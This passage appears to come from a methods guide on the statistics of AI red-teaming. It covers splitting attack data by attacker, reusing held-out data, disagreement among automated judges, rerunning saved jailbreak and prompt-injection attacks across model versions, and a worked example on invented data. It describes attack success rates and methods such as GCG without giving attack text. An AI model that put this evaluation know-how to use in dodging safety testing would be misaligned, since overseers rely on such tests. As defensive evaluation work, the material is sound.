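| Human or automated attacks | The habits of a few people or of one attacking model | A shared judge or an unrealistic test setting |
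| Language | Weaknesses tied to the wording of one language | Translated copies of the same attacks |

**Internal and external testers** have different reasons to err. A lab's staff may prefer to find few failures, while contestants who win money for successful attacks want to find many. If both groups find that the model assists with fraud more often than the tolerated rate, neither incentive alone explains the result. If only the external testers find this, the staff may have tried less hard, or the external testers may have had better attacks. The lab can investigate by having each group run the other's attacks.

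**Human and automated attackers** tend to try different things. Pfister and colleagues observe that automated methods often produce less varied attacks, while manual red teaming is expensive. If only people can elicit a failure, the automated attacker may never have tried their approach. A failure that only the automated attacker can elicit may depend on a large number of attempts or on strange strings that no person would produce. Both kinds of failure are real, but they need different fixes.

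**Language** is the hardest factor to interpret. In the competition, 1.9% of attempts in foreign or mixed languages succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. The models may have resisted these attempts better, or the people who made them may have been less skilled. A judge could also miss harmful answers in a language it handles poorly, so a lab that splits by language should check the judge in each language.

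The lab can choose the factor after looking at some of its data. Before the split, Roy and colleagues let all the researchers examine the treatment and background variables but not the outcomes. In a red team, everyone may therefore see who attacked, when, in what language and with what text, but not the model's responses or the judge's verdicts.

A significant result in only one part does not establish that the two parts disagree. Suppose staff get the model to assist with fraud in seven of 50 attempts, and outsiders do so in four of 50. Only the staff's result is significant at 0.025, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). If there were 12 successes in one part and two in the other, p would be 0.008, and the lab should look for a cause.

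A lab with three sources of attacks, such as staff, contractors and an automated system, might want three teams. Roy and colleagues simulated two ways of organising them. Three teams gave no meaningful gain over two when each explored one part of the data and their plans were merged in a simple way. Statistical power could fall when each team explored two parts and planned tests for the third, because exploration used so much of the data.

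### Attacks that nobody sampled at random

Red-teamers look where they expect to find failures, so their success rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter one. Finding no failures doesn't put an upper limit on that rate either. Suppose a model always fails on one topic, which has a 0.1% chance of coming up in each test prompt but makes up half of what users ask. There is a 74% chance that 300 test prompts won't reveal this failure.

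Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries to measure how much test prompts can differ from ordinary use. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary conversations, and malicious users may write prompts much more like the benchmark prompts.

Another reason the competition's rates differ from those in deployment is that participants could see the whole conversation before the injected text and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single chance to succeed.

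A held-out test does not remove these differences, because the held-out attempts come from the same red team. The test can support a claim about the failure rate under the kind of attacks the lab collected, so the testing plan should describe how the lab recruited attackers and what it allowed them to do.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Comparisons between models are also unreliable if attackers choose their targets. The competition hid the models' names and randomised which one each participant saw first, but participants could switch freely. Most models had 130 to 160 participants, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of participants and the success rate. They take this as evidence that the differences in success rate come from the models, but the participants who chose each model may still have differed in skill or persistence.

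The ranking changed when the organisers ran one set of 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the most vulnerable by far, with a success rate of 8.5%. In the reruns its rate was 45%, below the 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. This comparison has its own bias, because most of the attacks had originally succeeded against weaker models. Only 44 had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and they worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

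Rerunning saved attacks can mislead a lab that wants to know whether a new version of a model is safer. If the lab saves only the attacks that beat the old version, and only half of those would succeed on it a second time, half the failures will appear fixed even if the model hasn't changed. The lab should rerun the attacks on both versions, or use a set of attacks that it chose without regard to the results.

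When the prompts are fixed, the lab can send each one to both versions and count the prompts whose results differ. If 14 prompts succeed only on the old version and 4 succeed only on the new one, the one-sided p-value for an improvement is 0.015, provided the prompts are independent.

An adaptive attacker cannot try both versions in this way, because anything the attacker learns from the first will help against the second. The lab should instead assign attackers to versions at random and not tell them which one they have. Ganguli and colleagues did this in 2022 with models of different sizes and kinds of safety training.

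Suppose a lab forms ten pairs of attackers with similar records. In each pair, a coin toss decides who attacks the new version and who attacks the old one. In nine pairs, the person attacking the new version gets more successes. If the versions were equally vulnerable, the better attacker in each pair would have had an even chance of being assigned the new version. The chance of the new version's attacker doing better in nine or more pairs would then be 11/1,024, or 0.011, so the lab can conclude that the new version is more vulnerable to these attackers.

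If the attackers had chosen which version to attack, better attackers might have preferred the new one. Γ measures this kind of hidden bias. At Γ = 2, the better attacker could get the new version two-thirds of the time, and the p-value could be as high as 0.10. Random assignment makes Γ equal to 1 by design. It gives the comparison a sound basis even though the attackers are not a random sample of any population, but the result still applies only to attackers and attacks like these.

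### Leakage between the parts

**Shared attack libraries** make two teams' data dependent even if the teams never communicate. If both draw on the same public collection, they test the same attacks twice. The lab can divide the library between them before they start, giving all variants of a template to the same team.

Staff can bias a confirmatory test without realising it by talking about the held-out data. Suppose a team cannot decide among five categories whose true rates all equal the tolerated rate, and a colleague mentions which one looks worst in the held-out data. Testing that category on the same data at the 0.05 level gives a 23% chance of a false claim. To prevent this, no one who has seen held-out results should discuss the plan with the people writing it.

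If engineers retrain the model after reading the planning sample, the held-out attempts still support claims about the old version, but the lab needs new attempts to support claims about the new one. Rerunning old templates is not enough, because the model may have learned to refuse them without becoming safer against other attacks. A model may also learn the habits of particular attackers. Anthropic's 2022 models with the strongest safety training had learned from its crowdworkers' earlier attacks, so they may have resisted those workers better than they would have resisted strangers.

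**New versions** make held-out data out of date even without a deliberate fix. The failure rate on the same set of attacks was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A testing plan should therefore name the exact version it covers, including its system prompt and safeguards.

Repeated use gradually turns held-out data into planning data. If a lab tests a claim on held-out data and writes its next plan in response to the result, that plan depends on that data, so the proof for a single split no longer applies.

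Cynthia Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout for this problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes their algorithm, Thresholdout, which works in four steps:

1. The analyst asks for an average, such as the failure rate in a category.
2. The algorithm compares the averages in the planning and held-out data, with some random noise added to the comparison.
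3. If the two are close, it returns the planning average, which reveals very little about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The method relies on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the probability of an answer. For Thresholdout, the limit is a factor of e^ε, where ε = 2B/(σn), B is the budget, σ is the scale of the noise and n is the number of held-out records. With a budget of five, noise of two percentage points and 60,000 records, the factor is 1.008, so a single record can hardly change the probability. With the example lab's 60 held-out attempts per category, the factor is more than 4,000, which is practically no protection. The lab could add more noise, but that would make the answers useless.

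More questions also require more data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes an efficient method whose required sample size grows with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions require about twice the data.

Revealing less about a small red-team dataset makes it easier to protect. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a guarded set that analysts use only to confirm hypotheses found elsewhere. Suppose a lab may run up to five tests on its held-out data, learns only whether each one passed, and stops at the first pass. The lab runs each later test only if all earlier ones failed, so the planning sample determines all five hypotheses in advance. Testing each at 0.05/5 = 0.01 keeps the family-wise error rate (FWER) at or below 0.05.

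If the lab continues after a pass, its next hypothesis can depend on the sequence of earlier passes and failures. Five tests then allow 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible hypotheses, and each test needs a significance level of 0.05/31 = 0.0016. Most labs will do better to collect new attempts.

### When one judge scores both parts

Even splitting the data by a meaningful factor does not reveal a judge's mistakes if the same judge scores both parts. Suppose a judge flags 20% of harmless refusals about weapons, perhaps because they contain the word "bomb". With 50 attempts in each part and a tolerated rate of 5%, a model that never fails would significantly exceed the limit in both parts 80% of the time. More data would make the false claim of replicability even more likely.

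Researchers often leave the definition of harm to the judge, the model that scores the responses. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences and journals. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, while another 23 gave none and 18 left it to the judge. Some judges count anything that isn't a refusal as harmful, while others count only answers that could plausibly cause harm.

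Wan and colleagues attacked two open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 520 harmful requests each, using GCG, a method that adds a computer-generated string to the request. They gave the same responses to eight automated judges, and one of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 by hand.

| Judge | Success rate on Llama 2 | Success rate on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
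| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The two automated judges rank the models in opposite order, but only the difference under OpenAI Moderation remains significant after correction for multiple tests. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 real failures, mostly fake news and other misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 harmless Llama 3 responses, nearly all of them refusals. That is 6.9% of the harmless responses, and at that rate a perfectly safe model would exceed a 5% limit.

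The choice of judge matters less when the differences between attacks are large. All eight judges rated a second attack, which disables a model's ability to refuse, as far more effective than GCG. The study used only two older models, English requests and one person's labels, so its error rates may not apply to current judges.

It is better to score both parts with the same two judges, which should make different kinds of mistakes, and to make a claim only if it holds under both. Using a different judge for each part would also stop one judge's mistakes from replicating, but any disagreement between the parts might then come from the judges. In most of the competition's scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model graded what the agent told the user. The program is unlikely to be misled by tone or wording.

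People can check the judges without reading every response. In Wan and colleagues' data, 122 of the 1,040 responses were flagged by at least one judge. One judge, Llama Guard 3, missed only three of the 48 real failures, so at least 45 of them are among those 122. A lab could have people read every response that any judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures all the judges miss. The readers should not know which part of the data a response came from.

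### Public datasets that could be split

To try splitting the data by attacker, an analyst needs a dataset that identifies the attackers and includes their failed attempts. Few large public datasets do both.

Dziemian and colleagues gave the competition's full dataset only to the UK and US government AI institutes, and gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open models. The public can download 95 attacks, all successful, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. *Gandalf the Red* comes with 279,000 public attacks, but an analyst would need to group them by session and player before splitting them, and they all try to extract a password.

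*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) analyses the logs of a hacking contest against AI systems. Each record includes the time, user, team and challenge, so the data could be split by team or date. But the contest had only 217 active players, and half of them solved at least 10 of the 11 challenges, so there is little difference between challenges to discover.

The oldest dataset, the 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected, is the most suitable. Anthropic has published it with an anonymous identifier for each attacker, so an analyst could pair the 324 attackers by how many attacks they made and assign one from each pair to each half. Each half would then have about 25 of the most prolific attackers. The two halves would also have different judges, because the attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

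However, the attackers chose their own topics, so an analyst would have to define the failure categories afterwards without looking at the ratings. The number of attacks per model also varies, from 1,151 to 17,739, because Anthropic needed extra data from one model for training. The models are far behind those of 2026, but the dataset could still show how much results change when the analyst splits by attacker instead of by attack.

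## A worked red-team analysis from counts to report

This section's example uses invented data because no published red-team analysis appears to combine exploration, held-out tests and a replicability claim, though several papers from 2026 use parts of the design.

The closest work is *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, by Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. They had AI models search for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as a tendency to write longer recipes in French than in English. When the searching model judged its own findings, roughly 40% to 95% of them were false. Madras and colleagues then used half of the queries for the search and tested each finding with new queries from the other half. This reduced the false share to about their 10% target, but it also lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. They control the false discovery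 rate instead of the family-wise error rate (FWER), study harmless behaviours and make no replicability claims.

*Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, applies a Bonferroni correction to 18 planned comparisons and labels all unplanned analyses exploratory. Sixteen of the 18 comparisons survived the correction. The three runs of each configuration were not independent, so the authors also repeated the analysis with one run of each, and 13 of the 16 stayed significant. The study had no held-out data. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) ran a fixed protocol once on held-out data and compared the results with the earlier ones in 32 tests. Two tests gave p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce, and neither survived correction.

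### The invented data and the testing plan

Before releasing a model, a lab tests it in 12 failure categories, with a tolerated failure rate of 2%. Its own staff make 150 attempts in each category and outside contractors make another 150, for a total of 3,600 attempts. Every attempt is independent and has its own template. Both groups work from the same instructions, and the judges do not know whose attempts they are scoring.

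Before anyone sees a result, the lab writes down four steps:

1. In each half, calculate the exact one-sided p-value of every category against the 2% limit.
2. Forward every category with a p-value below 0.05 to the other half.
3. Test the forwarded categories there with Holm's procedure at a level of 0.025.
4. Make a failure claim if a category passes in either half, and a replicability claim if it passes in both.

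This is automated cross-screening, so one analyst can carry it out in both directions.

If the true rate were exactly 2%, the probability of k or more successes in 150 attempts would be

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(150, i) × 0.02ⁱ × 0.98¹⁵⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 150.

This gives 0.082 for six successes and 0.032 for seven, so the analyst forwards a category only if it has at least seven. Three categories reach seven in one or both halves. "Cyber" here means help with hacking.

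| Category | Staff successes | p-value | Contractor successes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 10 | 0.0009 | 9 | 0.0034 |
| Fraud | 7 | 0.032 | 8 | 0.011 |
| Self-harm | 8 | 0.011 | 4 | 0.35 |

### Testing in both directions

All three categories qualify in the staff half, so the analyst tests them on the contractors' attempts. Only cyber and fraud qualify in the contractor half, so the analyst tests those two on the staff's attempts.

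| Half used for the test | Category | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Cyber | 0.0034 | 0.025/3 = 0.0083 | Passes |
| Contractors | Fraud | 0.011 | 0.025/2 = 0.0125 | Passes |
| Contractors | Self-harm | 0.35 | 0.025 | Does not pass |
| Staff | Cyber | 0.0009 | 0.025/2 = 0.0125 | Passes |
| Staff | Fraud | 0.032 | 0.025 | Does not pass |

The lab can therefore make two failure claims, for cyber and fraud, and one replicability claim, for cyber. The cyber result would hold even with the Bonferroni correction in both halves, since its r-value would be 2 × 3 × 0.0034 = 0.020, which is below 0.05.

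The fraud result is less secure than the cyber result. Fraud passes in the contractor half only because Holm's procedure relaxes the threshold after cyber passes. Under the Bonferroni correction, all three categories would have to meet 0.0083, and fraud's p-value of 0.011 would not. The fraud claim is also narrower than the cyber claim, because it is only that the failure rate exceeds 2% in at least one half. The staff still succeeded in 4.7% of their fraud attempts, and one more success would have made fraud a replicated failure too.

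Self-harm looked worse than fraud in the staff's attempts, with eight successes against seven, but the contractors had only four successes on self-harm. The analyst never tested self-harm on the staff's attempts because it had not reached the required eight successes in the contractors' attempts. The two groups may not really differ, since a gap as large as eight against four would arise by chance more than a third of the time if their true success rates were equal (p = 0.38). The contractor test was also weak. If the contractors' true success rate on self-harm were 4%, twice the limit, there would have been only about a 25% chance of reaching eight successes.

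### What simpler analyses would have claimed

An analyst who ignored the split could test each category on all 300 attempts.

| Category | Successes in 300 | p-value | Uncorrected, at 0.05 | Holm, 12 categories | Cross-screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 19 | 0.00001 | Failure claim | Failure claim | Failure claim, replicated |
| Fraud | 15 | 0.0012 | Failure claim | Failure claim | Failure claim |
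| Self-harm | 12 | 0.019 | Failure claim | No claim | No claim |

Without correction, 11 successes are enough for significance, so self-harm is added to the list. But if the true rate were exactly 2% in all 12 categories, this method would produce at least one false claim 39% of the time.

Holm's procedure on all 300 attempts gives the same two failure claims as cross-screening, and by a wider margin. Fraud's p-value of 0.0012 is well below its threshold of 0.05/11 = 0.0045, whereas in cross-screening it only just passed. In this example, the split found no failure that a plain correction would have missed, but it did show that cyber exceeds the limit for both groups of attackers.

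The choice of error rate matters more than the choice between these two methods. Suppose the lab controlled the false discovery rate at 10%, as Madras and colleagues did. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, would compare the third-smallest of the 12 p-values, self-harm's 0.019, with 3 × 0.1/12 = 0.025. Self-harm would therefore count as a discovery.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

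Self-harm has dropped out of the failure claims, and a careless summary might now list it among the categories where the lab "found no problem". A safety claim needs a test of the opposite null hypothesis, with a p-value no higher than 0.0042 after the Bonferroni correction. For no successes and for at most one success in 300 attempts, the p-values are

0.98³⁰⁰ = 0.0023 and 0.98³⁰⁰ + 300 × 0.02 × 0.98²⁹⁹ = 0.017.

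Only a category with no successes can pass, and in the invented data that is child sexual exploitation. Biological weapons had one success, so it does not pass. Self-harm had 12 successes, an observed rate of 4%, and a p-value of 0.99, so the lab can't call it either failing or safe.

The one safety claim depends heavily on the attempts being independent. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses the same kind of exact test against a limit of 2.5%, and recalculates its results as if its records held less information than their number suggests, down to a fortieth. The invented claim could tolerate only a small reduction of this kind, because it needs at least 272 clean independent attempts. If the lab had written 75 templates and made four attempts from each, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts from the same template, the p-value would rise to 0.0053 and the lab could no longer make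 the claim.

The lab has also run two analyses, each with up to a 5% chance of a false claim, so the chance of at least one false claim across both could be as high as 10%. The lab could hold the total to 5% by giving each analysis 0.025, but the threshold for a safety claim would then be 0.0021. The lab would need 306 clean attempts to meet that threshold, and 300 would fall just short. It would also lose the fraud claim, because the threshold for fraud in the contractor half would fall to 0.00625. Of the three claims about failure and safety, only the one for cyber would remain, though it would still replicate. The example keeps the two separate budgets, and a lab that does the same should say so next to its results.

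### The table to publish

The published table should list all 12 categories, whether or not the lab can claim anything about them.

| Category | Staff successes (of 150) | Contractor successes (of 150) | Observed rate | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 10 | 9 | 6.3% | 3.9–9.7% | Failure claim, replicated |
| Fraud | 7 | 8 | 5.0% | 2.8–8.1% | Failure claim, at least one half |
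| Self-harm | 8 | 4 | 4.0% | 2.1–6.9% | No claim |
| Election misinformation | 5 | 5 | 3.3% | 1.6–6.0% | No claim |
| Privacy leaks | 6 | 3 | 3.0% | 1.4–5.6% | No claim |
| Illegal drugs | 3 | 5 | 2.7% | 1.2–5.2% | No claim |
| Harassment | 4 | 2 | 2.0% | 0.7–4.3% | No claim |
| Conventional weapons | 2 | 3 | 1.7% | 0.5–3.8% | No claim |
| Stalking | 2 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.4–3.4% | No claim |
| Violent extremism | 1 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.2–2.9% | No claim |
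| Biological weapons | 0 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.0–1.8% | No claim |
| Child sexual exploitation | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0–1.2% | Safety claim |

The intervals are exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals for the average rate over the two groups. The common textbook approximation fails for counts this small. As *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) points out, it gives an interval of zero width when there are no successes and can extend below zero. For biological weapons, the approximate interval would run from −0.3% to 1.0%, while the exact upper limit is 1.8%.

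The whole interval for self-harm lies above 2%, and the whole interval for biological weapons lies below it, yet neither category has a claim. Each interval describes one category on its own, while the status column accounts for the lab having tested 12 categories. A reader who already cared only about self-harm before seeing the results has good reason to give the interval more weight than the status.

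The text above the table should name the exact model version, the tolerated rate, the judges and the unit the lab counted as an attempt. Kaur proposes a longer template with 22 items for each category, including the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between related attempts, and the procedure's success rate on a positive control. If attempts are correlated, Kaur would print the exact interval on the actual counts beside one from a beta-binomial model.

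### Omissions that would mislead

Dropping the nine rows marked "No claim", the most tempting cut, would leave readers with two failures and one safe category. They would not learn that the model assisted with self-harm 12 times, and they could not check the correction, which depends on how many categories the lab tested. Publishing only the overall rate would hide even more. The model failed in 92 of 3,600 attempts, or 2.6%, which looks only slightly above the limit, but the rate for cyber is three times the limit.

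Merging categories can also remove a row from the results table. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) starts from a public collection of attacks in 19 categories. The authors drop espionage and tax evasion, which had 18 and 26 attacks, and merge five other sparse categories into neighbouring ones, such as self-harm into hate speech, leaving 12. They disclose these changes and apply them throughout, so a reader can undo them. If the lab in the example merged self-harm with harassment without disclosing it, the new row would show 18 successes in 600 attempts, a rate of 3.0%. The p-value would rise from 0.019 to 0.061, and "self-harm" would no longer appear in the table.

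Failed runs, which crash or time out before the model complies or refuses, can change a result without changing the number of recorded successes. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), 4.1% of runs failed in one condition and 5.9% in another. The paper therefore reports the result three times: with failed runs excluded, with all of them counted as unsuccessful attacks, and with all of them counted as successful attacks.

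Suppose one of the 300 attempts at child sexual exploitation had crashed. The safety claim would hold if the lab left that attempt out or counted it as unsuccessful, but counting it as a success would raise the p-value to 0.017 and the claim would fail. The lab should publish the number of crashed attempts in every row so that readers can see which claims depend on how those attempts are counted.

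*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) is a good model for this kind of accounting. It reports all 300 runs its authors planned for a replication, including 24 that stopped at a ten-step limit. The five configurations had 36 attack runs each, and harm occurred in 12, 6, 0, 4 and 1 of them. The paper discloses that each set of 36 runs consisted of 18 tasks performed twice, so the result of zero harm covers only 18 different attacks. It also states that matching an earlier total is not an independent statistical replication.

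Success rates are hard to interpret when a report leaves out the attackers' instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The same automated attacker used each of the 45 versions to make 100 attacks on each of five models, or 22,500 attacks in all. Instructions that included examples tended to produce higher success rates, while those that defined the harm produced lower ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when the level of detail was in between.

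All five sets were written for people, but the experiment used only AI attackers, so the effect on human red-teamers could be larger or smaller. The effect is still a reason to give both halves the same instructions. If the staff had worked from examples of self-harm requests and the contractors had not, that difference alone might explain why one group had eight successes and the other four.

A lab might also leave out the cutoff for forwarding. The plan in the example used 0.05. Roy and colleagues used 0.025 for automated cross-screening on their own data, which would have been equally reasonable here. With that cutoff, the analyst would not have forwarded fraud from the staff half, where its p-value was 0.032. The analyst would then have tested fraud only on the staff's attempts, a test it does not pass, and the lab would have reported one failure instead of two. A lab that tried both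 cutoffs after seeing the data could choose whether to report fraud as a failure, so it should publish the cutoff and the date it was set.

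## What the design costs and when another method does better

In the worked example, splitting the data mainly contributed a replicability claim. A lab deciding whether to split its data needs to know how many attempts such a claim requires and whether another method could answer its question with fewer.

### The price in attempts

Suppose a lab wants to show that its new model fails less often than the old one. If the old model's failure rate in a category is p₁ and the new model's is p₂, a one-sided test needs about

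n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent attempts on each model. Here z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, the error level of the test. The corresponding value for β, the chance of missing the improvement, is z_β. At an error level of 0.05 and a power of 80%, they are 1.645 and 0.842. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives

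(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.014875 / 0.005² ≈ 3,680.

A stricter error level changes only z_α. The table also shows a fall from 8% to 4%, which takes far fewer attempts to detect.

| Test | Error level | Attempts per model, 1% to 0.5% | Attempts per model, 8% to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category, no correction | 0.05 | 3,680 | 430 |
| Each of 12 categories, Bonferroni, undivided data | 0.05/12 | 7,200 | 850 |
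| Each of three forwarded categories, in one tested half | 0.025/3 | 6,230 | 730 |

Cross-screening tests both halves, so reaching the last row's figure in each would take 12,460 attempts per category. The lab can use fewer because a rejection in either half is enough for a claim. If it forwards three categories in each direction, all with p-values of 0.05 or less, it needs about 10,700 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 1% to 0.5%, about 50% more than the Bonferroni correction needs. An 80% chance of a replicability claim takes about 15,800 attempts, more than twice as many as the Bonferroni correction needs.

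Testing one model against a fixed limit takes fewer attempts than comparing two models, because the limit has no sampling error. To detect a true rate of 10% when the tolerated rate is 5%, the lab needs roughly 150 attempts without correction, 270 with the Bonferroni correction for 12 categories, and 240 in each tested half if it forwards three categories. Exact tests need somewhat more.

Public test suites are much smaller than the comparison between models requires. Kaur examined eight, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Their power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% to 59%. HarmBench, a widely used collection of 400 harmful requests, has 19% power. When the starting rate is 8%, half of the suites are large enough to detect a halving, but only if the lab treats each suite as a single category. If AdvBench's 520 prompts were divided evenly among 12 categories, each would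 have about 43.

Some red-team studies have only a handful of attempts per category. *AMT-X* (2026) tests an automated method that attacks models over several turns of conversation, using 42 attacks with at most six per category, and advises readers to treat the category results as qualitative evidence. Six successes in six attempts give a 95% interval of 54% to 100% for the success rate, which is enough to show that a failure is common. Six attempts per category are too few to rank the categories, though, because a difference between six successes and four could easily be chance (one-sided p = 0.23).

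### Ways to make attempts cheaper

Repeating the same requests adds less information than collecting the same number of independent responses. In an experiment described in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), researchers sent each of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT suite 25 times to a small Qwen model with a basic safety instruction. One automated judge marked 46 of the 7,825 responses (0.6%) as unsafe, and all 46 came from six requests. Those figures imply a correlation of at least 0.27 between responses to the same request. Using that correlation to calculate the design effect, the 7,825 responses were equivalent to no more than about 1,000 independent ones.

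Pairing, which sends the same prompts to both models and counts only those whose results differ, can save more attempts. In the best case, every prompt that succeeds against the new model also succeeds against the old one. Five changed results are then enough for significance, and the lab has an 80% chance of seeing at least five with about 1,340 prompts, compared with 3,680 unpaired attempts per model. If the two models fail on unrelated prompts, pairing saves almost nothing.

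*SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents stay within their authorization, compares conditions on the same 45 scenarios. A two-sided test at 0.05 then needs at least six changed results, all in the same direction, so no change smaller than 13 percentage points can reach significance. According to the benchmark's own power analysis, 45 scenarios are enough for its main results but too few for nine others, mostly smaller effects.

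Automation lowers the price of each prompt. *AutoRISE* (2026) used an AI agent to develop attack strategies in two runs, which together cost $115.85 in model fees. More than half of that went to judging the responses. Testing another model with the finished attacks cost $1 to $3. One search run in *AgenticRed* (2026) cost about $500 to $1,000, mainly for five days of computing.

These prices do not directly show what an independent attempt would cost. If the lab counts a complete search as one attempt, 100 searches at AgenticRed's price would cost $50,000 to $100,000. AutoRISE is cheap to run on each new model because it reuses the same strategies, but that reuse also makes the attacks resemble one another.

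Human experts cost far more. If an attempt takes half an hour and an expert earns $100 an hour, 7,200 attempts cost $360,000 for one category and one model. Cross-screening would add $175,000. Few labs will make thousands of human attempts in every category, so most human red teams can detect only large differences.

### When cross-screening loses

Zhao and colleagues warn that their method does poorly under conditions found in many red-team reports. They expect it to do worse than Holm's procedure when there are ten or fewer hypotheses and researchers care mainly about results that allow for little or no hidden bias (a Γ of 1 or 1.1). They think it is a mistake to use the method in a randomised experiment with few hypotheses, but that it can become attractive with perhaps 100 or more hypotheses and a Γ of at least 1.25.

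Twelve categories are much closer to ten than to 100. A test against a fixed tolerated rate does not involve Γ, and a comparison between models has a Γ of 1 if the lab assigns attackers at random. The warning therefore applies to most tests a lab would want to run. The main exception is a comparison in which attackers chose their own targets.

Halving the data usually reduces statistical power more than shortening the list of tests increases it. An effect that gives a p-value of 0.0013 on all the data typically gives about 0.017 on half of it, 13 times as large. Forwarding two categories in each direction cuts the number of tests from 12 to four, which makes the correction only three times smaller.

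With a Bonferroni correction, the number of attempts needed per category grows much more slowly than the list of categories. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 7,200 attempts per category with 12 categories, about 10,200 with 100 and about 13,300 with 1,000. The lab has to make those attempts in every category, though, so a longer list still raises the total.

Yin and Small found the same in simulations that tested 1,000 outcomes, a tenth of which had real effects. With 200 matched pairs and no hidden bias, the Bonferroni correction on all the data detected 35% of the effects, compared with 31% for the best split that controlled the FWER. The split detected more only when Γ reached 1.5, and then by less than one percentage point. A long list of hypotheses therefore doesn't justify splitting by itself.

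### When splitting still pays

Splitting is most useful when the lab does not know in advance which hypothesis to test. A World Bank blog post illustrates this with a calculation based on work by Marcel Fafchamps and Julien Labonne. Suppose a test on the full data has 99% power, but the researcher has a 50% chance of naming the right hypothesis beforehand. The chance of a true discovery is then 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5%. A test on half the data has 86% power, so a researcher who looks for the effect in one half and tests it again in the other has a 0.86 × 0.86 = 74% chance of finding and confirming it.

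By the same arithmetic, a researcher with more than a 75% chance of naming the right hypothesis should not split the data. The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of splitting, because it ignores any correction for false leads that the researcher carries forward along with the real effect.

A lab can test many such hypotheses on red-team data. Suppose it has 20 attempts for each of the 600 combinations of 12 categories, ten languages and five types of attack. The tolerated success rate is 5%, but role-play attacks in Portuguese succeed 20% of the time in every category. With a Bonferroni correction for 600 tests, a combination needs at least seven successes in 20 attempts to be flagged, and one with a true success rate of 20% reaches that threshold only 9% of the time.

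A team exploring half the data could notice the pattern and merge all 12 Portuguese role-play combinations into one hypothesis. The other half would contain 120 such attempts. Even if the team also forwarded two other hypotheses, the confirming test would succeed more than 99% of the time. If the lab had thought of this hypothesis beforehand, it could have tested all 240 attempts without splitting.

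The design can only confirm patterns that exploration finds, and exploration usually misses weak ones. Zhao and colleagues calculate the chance that, among 100 outcomes with 100 observations each, the only one with a real effect has the highest average. The chance is 99% if the effect is half a standard deviation, 50% if it is a quarter, and 8% if it is a tenth.

A lab can also put a limit on how common an undiscovered failure might be. The authors of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) preregistered a maximum number of new failure types, M, and an overall error budget of 0.05. They assume that their audit will recognise any type that appears at least ten times among N sampled items. They then find the smallest rate θ at which

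P(a type with rate θ appears fewer than ten times) ≤ 0.05/M.

Summed over M types, these probabilities give at most a 5% chance of missing one or more types at least that common. With N = 10,000 and M = 10, θ is about 0.20%. Raising M to 100 increases θ only to 0.24%. The method needs no split, but auditors must recognise a new type after ten examples, and they may not if the examples look unrelated.

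### Holm's procedure with fixed categories

When the lab has listed a dozen categories before collecting data, Holm's procedure on all the attempts should be the default. It uses the full sample, but it can't validly test a category that someone invents after seeing the results, and it doesn't support a claim of replicability.

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) applied it to 21 tests of whether a change that makes models run faster also makes them comply with more harmful requests. The tests covered seven models and three ways of presenting each request. The researchers disclose that they fixed the list of tests after the first two models had run, so their choice of tests was not fully independent of the data.

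Holm's advantage over the Bonferroni correction is small when few effects are real. After rejecting two of 12 hypotheses, the analyst tests the next one at 0.05/10 = 0.005. Detecting the fall from 1% to 0.5% at that level takes 6,950 attempts, compared with 7,200 under Bonferroni. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) found a similarly modest gain across 1,296 product experiments at Spotify. Holm's procedure raised the share of passing changes by about four to five percentage points when the correction covered only the measures a change was meant to improve.

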